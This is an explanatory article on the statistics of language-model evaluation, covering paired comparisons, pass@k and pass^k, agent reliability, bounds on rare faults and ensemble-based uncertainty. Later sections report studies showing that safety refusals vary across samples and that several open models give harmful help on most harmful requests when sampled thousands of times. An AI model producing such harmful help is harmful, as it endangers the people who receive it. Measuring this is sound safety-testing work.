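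Repetition helps less when the models are good at different prompts. In Miller's case B_diff is 1/12, and each W is 1/6 if the models' answers are sampled. With 198 prompts, going from one sample per prompt to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8, and more samples can't lower it below 5.7.

The formula seems to work on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* tested this kind of calculation on four benchmarks, using five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the recommended number of questions, the actual power was between 80% and 83%.

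Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each agent would need to run the 500 software-repair tasks to detect an improvement of a given size, using their median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points. Two runs are enough to detect a 5-point improvement, but a 2-point improvement takes nine and a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation counts only run-to-run noise, so it applies to the fixed-set target, which is whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

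They estimated that noise from the spread of ten overall scores, which is inefficient. If the samples for each prompt are independent, calculating the variance within each prompt and averaging over the prompts is much better. In a simulation by Wang with 100 prompts and five samples per prompt, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual prompts.

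### Wang's measurements across many benchmarks

In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Wang made paired comparisons between all models on each of many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the output noise in a paired difference was usually larger than the between-prompt noise, so averaging repeated samples can greatly increase a comparison's statistical power.

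Each model answered each of the 500 competition maths problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar success rates on individual problems, which makes B_diff small. Even the weak models had some chance of solving most of the problems they usually failed.

Because B_diff is so small, subtracting the leftover output noise, here (Ŵ_old + Ŵ_new)/K, matters much more than it does for a single score. On the invented benchmark with five samples per prompt, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.0416, 17 times the true B_diff. On MATH500, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

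On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise in the paired difference came from the outputs at temperature 0.8 and from differences between prompts at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. This fits Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can move variance from the outputs to the prompts.

Wang's published data also cover 150 models on each of two software-repair benchmarks. The table shows typical standard errors in percentage points, first with one sample per task and then with the output noise removed.

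| Benchmark | Tasks | Single score | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 → 1.3 | 1.5 → 0.25 |

These results matter for training curves, which plot a model's score at successive checkpoints. Developers often judge a benchmark's noise by how much the curve jumps around. Wang considers this reasonable when output noise dominates. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same abilities and are scored on the same tasks, so most of the jumps come from randomness in the outputs, and averaging several answers per task should smooth the curve.

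The total noise turned out to be easy to predict. With one sample per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two models with similar scores is about the same as the standard error of either score alone. Wang explains this with a Beta distribution of success probabilities that puts most prompts near 0 or 1. For a model with average score μ, W and B are then each half of μ(1 − μ). If two models have the same success probability on every prompt, B_diff is zero and their output noise adds up to μ(1 − μ), the total variance of a single result.

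This rule is useful for reading a leaderboard. With 500 tasks and scores near 60%, the standard error of a single score is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points between two single passes is not significant. On the invented benchmark the rule gives 4.9 points, close to the true 4.5. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score little better than guessing, because their results are then nearly independent and the error is larger than the rule gives.

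All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of score, such as ratings of writing. Wang also did not correct for related questions, such as SWE-bench tasks from the same code repository. The 0.22 points for SWE-bench Verified may therefore be too low for judging performance on tasks from other repositories.

### Why repetition can add little to a score but a lot to a comparison

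Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of only 1.34. The apparent conflict with Wang's results arises because the two studies mostly measured different things. In Wang's figures for SWE-bench Verified, removing the output noise reduces the variance of a single score by a factor of about 1.5, which is within the range Zhou's team found, and the variance of a paired difference by a factor of about 75. Differences in difficulty between tasks account for most of the error in a single score, but they largely cancel when two models attempt the same tasks.

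Temperature also matters. At the low temperature Zhou's team used, variation between prompts can dominate even in a paired comparison, as it did on CRUXEval.

This probably happened on their leaderboard, where most neighbouring models could not be told apart after five runs despite the pairing. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.1 mini by 0.6 points and won 57% of the resamples, which implies a standard error of roughly 3 points. Output noise over five runs would alone give a standard error of only about 1.4 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the two models being good at different problems, and only testing on more problems would reduce that part. Even if the comparison were limited to the 99 problems in the test, detecting a gap this small with 80% power would take more than 200 runs per model.

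When comparing two similar models at an ordinary temperature, drawing more samples per prompt is often more useful than adding new prompts. A short pilot with both models gives a rough idea of whether this is true for them.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

Pairing can also reduce the output noise if both models sample with the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. With the same random numbers, the two models choose the same token whenever their probabilities match. Sharing the numbers doesn't change either model's success probability.

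Suppose the middle 40 prompts of the invented benchmark were true-or-false questions with one-token answers. With independent sampling, the two models would disagree on half of them in a single pass. With shared random numbers, they would disagree on only a tenth, because the new model would be right whenever the old one was. The standard error of the difference would fall from 4.5 points to 2.0, about what five independent samples per prompt would give.

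In the team's tests on multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing random numbers between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters cut the samples needed for the same accuracy by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. The method requires access to token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it best suits a developer comparing versions of one model.

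Shared random numbers leave the average difference in scores unchanged, but they can change a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer. Similar models give more tied answers when they use the same random numbers. In one test, a Llama model and a compressed copy of it ranked joint first with independent sampling, but the original ranked first alone with shared random numbers. Testers who report win rates should therefore state which method they used.

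### Many models and many benchmarks

A leaderboard involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

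Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before the correction and three afterwards. Pairing lowered the typical standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but did not change the number of significant pairs.

Recent agents are also hard to rank. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agent configurations once each on 100 public tasks that involved predicting the results of laboratory experiments. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 17 of the 78 pairs differed significantly, all of them between a group of six stronger configurations and a group of seven weaker ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both in the stronger group, so the results do not establish which is better.

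Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs with safety refusals, so only 28 of the 116 public and private tasks had scores for all 13 configurations. A paired comparison can use only the prompts both models completed, and these may not be typical of the rest.

A difference too small to detect on one benchmark may show up across several. Wang suggests adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Three independent benchmarks with a z-score of 1.2 each would give 3.6/√3, or 2.1, which is barely significant.

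### When the average is the wrong thing to compare

With enough samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to detect a one-point gap. About 375 answers per question from each model would detect the gap with 80% power, but a tester would still have to decide whether one point matters.

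The average can also rise even if the best answer a user could get doesn't improve. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90% of the time. If a user samples either model many times and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right on almost every question. Training that makes a model more consistent may therefore raise its average without helping users who already use majority voting.

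The model with the higher average score can even be the worse choice. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can reliably check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user can keep sampling until one passes. The first model will then eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half.

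## Success in at least one try, success in every try, and rare outputs

An average score does not show how a model's successes are spread over repeated tries at the same task. Two other measures do. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a prompt has success probability p_i, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k and all succeed with probability p_i^k. Averaging over prompts gives

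pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

pass^k = average of p_i^k

At k = 1, both equal the ordinary average. The table shows three benchmarks of 100 prompts with the same average, starting with the one from the earlier sections.

| Success probabilities | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts at 1, 40 at 0.5, 20 at 0 | 60% | 79% | 41% |
| 60 prompts at 1, 40 at 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
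| All 100 prompts at 0.6 | 60% | 99% | 8% |

In the first row, each of the 40 middle prompts has a 1 in 32 chance of five failures and the same chance of five successes. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 80%, the share of prompts the checkpoint can solve, and pass^k falls towards 40%, the share it always solves. Putting the average score of 0.6 straight into the formulas gives the last row, whatever the real probabilities are.

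### Estimating both measures

A tester who has taken m samples of a prompt and counted c successes can estimate both measures for any k up to m:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The first estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The second comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that also introduced the pass^k metric.

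Any k of the m samples are a fair set of k tries. The formulas compute the share of these sets that contain at least one success, for pass@k, or only successes, for pass^k. With 7 successes in 10 samples and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets. In 21 of them all five samples succeed, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. Every set contains at least one success, because there are only three failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

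It is tempting to raise the observed success rate to the fifth power instead, which gives 0.7^5, or 16.8%. This *plug-in* estimate is biased. The simplest case is k = 2, where the average of p̂² over repeated tests is

p² + p(1 − p)/m

The extra term is the variance of the observed rate. With two samples of a prompt whose success probability is 0.5, the observed rate is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its square averages 0.375, although the true chance of two successes is 0.25. For pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that plugging in the observed rate consistently gave too low a figure. On the invented benchmark with five samples per prompt, plug-in estimates would average 44% for pass^5 and 76% for pass@5, which overstates the model's consistency and understates the benefit of retries.

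Both formulas also require interchangeable tries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds when earlier tries leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If an agent's first try cancels a booking and nobody restores it, the second try is a different task.

### Twenty tries at 507 office tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 tries at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The software reset the company's records before every try, and a program then checked whether the agent had made exactly the right changes. The table shows five of the models, with the last column calculated from the paper's count of tasks that each model completed correctly all 20 times.

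| Model | Average (pass@1) | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It solved 231 tasks in every try and 147 in none, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A company could assign GPT-6 Astra only the tasks it always solves, but would have to check nearly all of Kimi-K3's work.

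The paper itself reports a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because it uses the plug-in estimate. Li and colleagues chose this knowingly, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so hardly separates weak models. But the plug-in estimate gives a score of 0.36 to a task with 19 successes in 20 tries, compared with 1 for a task with no failures. A smaller k would be a better solution, since 20 samples are enough for an unbiased and much less coarse estimate of pass^5.

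Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer. Another language model played this role, and its outputs were also somewhat random, so the agent received slightly different wording each time.

The high figures for at least one success in 20 are also hard to use in practice. The team examined 79,853 failed tries by 12 of the models. In 81% of those tries, the agent had changed some record and then ended the conversation normally, so someone who saw only the conversation would often have had no reason to retry.

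Programming agents show the same spread. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on 500 software repairs. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every repair had been equally hard for this agent, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%, so differences between tasks still account for much of the pattern. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged a pass@1 of 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

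*Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in the first results from *τ-bench*, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight tries.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

pass^k mixes skill with steadiness, because a model has to solve a task before it can solve it every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. They are the Princeton University group that commented on NIST's draft guide, and this is a later version of the study behind that comment, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, five times each. The team used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

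The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, so most of the variation in those models' outputs came from sources such as rounding. They acknowledge that this may overstate how reliable the agents would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

The study has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The measure closest to pass^k is *outcome consistency*, the average over tasks of

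(2p̂_i − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The expression equals 1 − 4p̂_i(1 − p̂_i), so with the true probabilities the average across tasks is 1 − 4W, or 0.60 on the invented benchmark. With only five runs per task, the average is typically too high, for the same reason that the uncorrected estimate of W is too low. The invented benchmark would typically score 0.68, and a model that succeeded on every task with probability 0.5 would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

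Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in a different order. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately from the oldest models to the newest on the airline tasks and barely improved on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The result may also be partly due to how consistency is measured, since an agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect score. This makes the consistency score misleading unless it is reported with an accuracy score. The team also says that the weights in the overall score are a matter of judgement, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample.

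### Which measure fits which use

Retrying helps when something can pick out the successful try. *τ-bench* recommends pass@k for work such as programming, where automated tests can check each attempt, and pass^k for work such as customer service. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, adopts pass^k because repeated tries are impractical there. By default, though, it reports pass^k at k = 1, which is the average success rate and doesn't measure consistency across tries.

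pass^k is the chance that k tries at the same task all succeed, not the chance of serving k different customers in a row, which depends only on the average success rate. If five customers bring five requests picked at random from the invented benchmark's prompts, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6^5, or 8%, although pass^5 is 41%. pass^k matters when the same task keeps coming back, such as a nightly report or a common type of refund, and a sensible k is the number of repetitions that have to go right.

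Researchers at Princeton University argue that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but inadequate for one that acts alone. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, since a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

### Outputs too rare to show up in a test

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer's record in one run out of 1,000. If an output has probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

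1 − (1 − q)^n

This is pass@k again, with the fault in place of the success.

| Probability of the output | Chance of seeing it in 10 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 29,956 |

Ten clean runs give almost no evidence about whether a model has a fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In a service that handled a million such requests a day, that fault would occur about 1,000 times a day.

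A tester who sees no faults in n samples can still put an upper limit on the probability. The limit is the largest q that would produce n clean samples 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

If none of the n samples has a fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault probability q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q for small q. After 300 samples without a fault, q is probably below 1%. A single fault among the n samples would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

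The meaning of the bound depends on what the tester sampled. Suppose 100 prompts with 30 samples each produce no faults. The average fault rate on those 100 prompts is then below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For any one of those prompts alone, the bound is 3/30, or 10%. For new prompts of the same kind, it is 3/100, or 3%, because 3% of such prompts could cause the fault every time and the test could have missed them all by chance. More samples of the same prompts would lower the first two bounds but not the third.

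These bounds don't apply to a different temperature, new instructions or an updated model. They also assume that the grader catches every fault.

### Do safety verdicts change between samples?

Safety tests commonly give a model harmful requests and check whether it refuses, often with one response per request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The verdict varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

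Those figures combine the effects of temperature and chance. With the temperature fixed at 1, verdicts differed across five responses for about 13% to 24% of the requests, compared with 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Counting partial help as refusal cut the average share of requests with changing verdicts from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Some of the changes came from the judge. One model gave five identical responses at temperature 0 to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because the model's training left unclear whether they count as harmful. The verdicts on that model's responses to 15 requests about self-harm were highly stable.

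For that model, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, and three responses matched it in 95.1%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per request. That is reasonable for finding the majority verdict, but the majority verdict can hide rare harmful responses. If a model gives harmful help once in 20 responses, its majority verdict is a refusal, and three samples would include no harmful response 86% of the time.

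Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates the failure rate per response. Models that scored similarly on about 90 safety prompts, with three samples per prompt at temperature 0, had substantially different failure rates when Broadwater sampled the same prompts more times at several temperatures. Gibberish counts as a failure, so a higher rate does not always mean that a model helps with harmful requests more often.

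A single response per request can miss harmful outputs that appear with repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. With one greedy response per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave harmful help at least once on 74.0%. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

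The percentages after 10,000 responses are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave harmful help. The large differences between models suggest that the results are not all judge error, but a tester who reports such figures should still have people check the flagged responses, particularly for requests with only one or two.

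### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Direct sampling can't reach the scale at which people use popular models. Showing that a fault has a probability below one in a million would take about three million samples without the fault. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They use each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Most prompts in a test may never produce the behaviour, but some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest gives some indication of what a larger set of prompts would contain.

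The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p)

and keeps the ten highest scores. Each of these has a rank. In a test of 1,000 prompts, for example, one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives reasons to expect that the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The team fits a line through the ten points, extends it to the share 1/n, and converts the score back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

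Suppose the line passes through a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst prompt in 100, and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. A straight line in the scores means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Its size would be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 60 responses. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly have produced no examples of the behaviour.

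Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 90,000 requests in the simulated deployments. Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were.

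A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error for the worst request was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, although many of those errors involved tiny probabilities. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they would falsely reassure a developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller test used actual sampled responses, usually 100 per request. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

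The extrapolation uses only ten values, so another test set can give a noticeably different line. It also assumes that the tail keeps its shape. If one prompt in 50,000 contained an unusual phrase that always triggers a fault, a test of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, and the ten highest scores would then not reflect the fault. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but people who want harmful output adapt to what works. Finally, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas real ones can involve billions of prompts.

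Better estimates of the elicitation probabilities would remove one weakness, the reliance on a single fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting needs. They then had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, and used 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. The unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set used for prediction, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own probability estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues in a similar way.

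Harmless-looking rewordings also changed the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. Even a very precise estimate from sampling one wording many times may therefore be little help in predicting the probability for another.

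## What sampling one model cannot show about its parameters

Drawing more samples from a checkpoint shows more precisely how that checkpoint answers a prompt, but not how other weights would answer it, even weights that fit the training data equally well. Estimating this parameter uncertainty requires several sets of weights or a substitute for them, and the substitutes that are practical to compute have so far captured only part of it.

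### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely answers have 2 bits, and an answer that never varies has 0. A 90/10 split between two answers has 0.47 bits. Testers should group answers by meaning before calculating entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different token sequences but the same answer.

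Suppose many sets of weights θ are plausible given the training data. Each gives its own probabilities for the answers to a prompt x. Averaging these probabilities, with more weight on the more plausible models, gives a combined prediction. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(combined prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(y; θ | x)

The average entropy on the right measures the randomness within each model's outputs. The last term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights, which is how much the entropy would fall on average if we learned which weights were right. It is zero if all the plausible models give the same probabilities. Researchers often call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

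For example, suppose two equally plausible models assign the same answer probabilities of 90% and 50%. The combined prediction is 70%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The two models' entropies are 0.47 and 1 bits, which average 0.73. The remaining 0.15 bits are the mutual information.

A tester with one checkpoint has only one set of probabilities to average. The combined prediction is then the checkpoint's own prediction, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. Drawing 10,000 samples instead of ten only improves the estimate of the checkpoint's own entropy, which tends to come out too low with few samples. Five samples of a 50/50 prompt give 0.83 bits on average, instead of 1. The zero follows from treating the checkpoint as the only plausible model, rather than from a measurement. Lin and colleagues warn that treating a deployed model this way means attributing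 all its uncertainty to chance, including any that comes from missing knowledge.

Grünefeld and colleagues prefer a version that uses variance. For one particular answer, with p as the probability a model gives it,

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across plausible models

This is the same law that was used to split a benchmark's variance into W and B, but with plausible models in place of prompts. Repeatedly sampling one model can't show how much plausible models differ, just as repeatedly sampling one prompt can't show how much prompts differ.

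### Three prompts with two possible answers

Suppose a tester asks three questions. The first is whether a fair coin will land heads, and every plausible model answers "heads" half the time. The second is whether a little-known bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. The training texts barely mention the bridge, so half of the plausible models always answer 1931 and the other half always 1932. The third is whether a certain house has an odd or an even number. No training text mentions the house, and every plausible model answers "odd" half the time.

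| Prompt | Entropy of one checkpoint | Entropy of the combined prediction | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Bridge (models learned different years) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| House number (no model learned it) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A tester who samples one checkpoint 1,000 times on the bridge prompt gets the same year every time, and there is a 50% chance that the year is wrong. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a consistent error. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "The Gangster" every time, but the correct answer was "The Kentuckian". The repeated answers alone can't show whether another plausible set of weights would have named a different film.

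Mutual information distinguishes the bridge from the other two cases, but it treats the house number exactly like the coin. Anyone could learn the house number by walking past the house, whereas no fact in any text would settle the next toss of a fair coin. The measure therefore counts ignorance shared by all the models in the ensemble (a group of models used together) as chance.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out more generally that the average entropy of an ensemble's members includes any ignorance they share. As an extreme case, they describe a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. This model is still perfectly *calibrated*, since a token to which it gives a 5% chance appears 5% of the time, and an ensemble of such models would agree completely.

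Shared errors are even harder to detect than shared ignorance. If every plausible model had learned the same wrong year for the bridge, one checkpoint's entropy and the mutual information would both be zero.

### Training several models

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 30 methods and notes what each measures. Every method it lists for parameter uncertainty requires fine-tuning and access to the model's internals. The methods that need only a model's text measure other things, such as the effect of an ambiguous prompt or the spread of the outputs.

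The most direct approach is to train several models separately and compare their predictions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Malinin and Gales used such an ensemble to calculate mutual information for single tokens and whole texts. The drawback is that five models take five times as much training as one.

Separately trained models also differ less than the full range of plausible models might. For example, refitting a least-squares line to the same three scattered points gives the same slope every time, even though so few points leave the true slope uncertain. Large neural networks reach different solutions from different random seeds, so varying the seed is a more useful stand-in for sampling plausible models there. But all the models in the ensemble still learn from the same data, and a different sample of text might have produced models outside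 the ensemble's range.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. They studied public models from several families and small character-level models they trained themselves. They combined the predictions of two or more models and measured how far the *loss*, the average surprise at the actual next token, fell below the individual models' average. This drop is the part of the error that disagreement between the models reveals. The combined model's remaining loss, above the minimum that no model could avoid, comes from errors the models share.

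Both parts shrink as models get larger, but the shared part shrinks faster. The team's fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 17% to 37%, depending on the family, and the shared part by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the error. The size of that share is uncertain because the team had to estimate the minimum loss, which nobody knows exactly.

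A cheaper option is to train one model partway and then finish several copies separately, each with the remaining data in a different order. The team tested this on its own small models and found that the lost share of the disagreement was roughly

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies have in common. Sharing the first 2.5% of training loses about 17% of the disagreement that fully separate models would show, and sharing half loses about 63%. If the curve continues, sharing 90% would lose about 82%. The exact numbers may not carry over to large models. Still, they are a reason to doubt any method that explores only the neighbourhood of one finished checkpoint.

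### Small add-ons to one model

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) requires even fewer resources. It freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A might together hold 65,536. A developer can train several additions with different seeds and treat each adapted model as one plausible model.

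*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses such a group to calculate mutual information at every token. It scores an output by averaging the highest 7% of these values, so that long stretches of routine text don't lower the score.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) replaces the group with a single add-on whose values follow a probability distribution, so the developer can draw several versions of it. Training it takes about 1.23 times as long as training an ordinary add-on and raises peak memory use by only 0.3%. Training a full ensemble takes about three times the memory of training a single model, according to the paper.

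Add-ons require fewer resources, but they also disagree much less. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of add-ons on a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training, the pairs disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully retrained copies from the same checkpoint. By the formula above, those copies had already lost about 70% of the disagreement between separate models, so the add-ons keep roughly 8% to 15% of it. The team notes that other researchers have reported good results for groups of add-ons in classification, but those researchers compared them with other fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, not with models trained separately from the start.

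Taparia and colleagues tested whether disagreement between add-ons reveals errors. They trained five add-ons each for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B and took one greedy answer from each add-on, so any entropy across the five answers comes from disagreement between the add-ons. They scored the method by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

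On TriviaQA, the add-ons had an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama and 0.498 for Gemma, no better than guessing, while five samples from a single model scored 0.731 and 0.636. On school maths problems, the add-ons scored 0.598 and 0.500, and the repeated samples 0.533 and 0.383. The add-ons probably did poorly on trivia because their answers differed too little, not because parameter uncertainty is irrelevant to trivia. If all five add-ons gave the same answer to nearly every question, nearly every question would get the same score, and the AUROC would be very close to 0.5.

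Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small *draft models* instead. Some servers already use these to speed up generation by proposing tokens for a larger model to check. The team estimates epistemic uncertainty by adding the disagreement among the drafts to the distance between their average prediction and the larger model's. They train the drafts on separate portions of the data to make them differ more. With 3-billion-parameter drafts and an 8-billion-parameter target, the method reduced estimation error by up to 37% compared with other methods.

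The reference value in that test is weak, though, because the team got it from three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, made by adding random noise to its weights. The method may estimate well how much such similar models differ and still miss most of the difference between separately trained models. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that supply only text.

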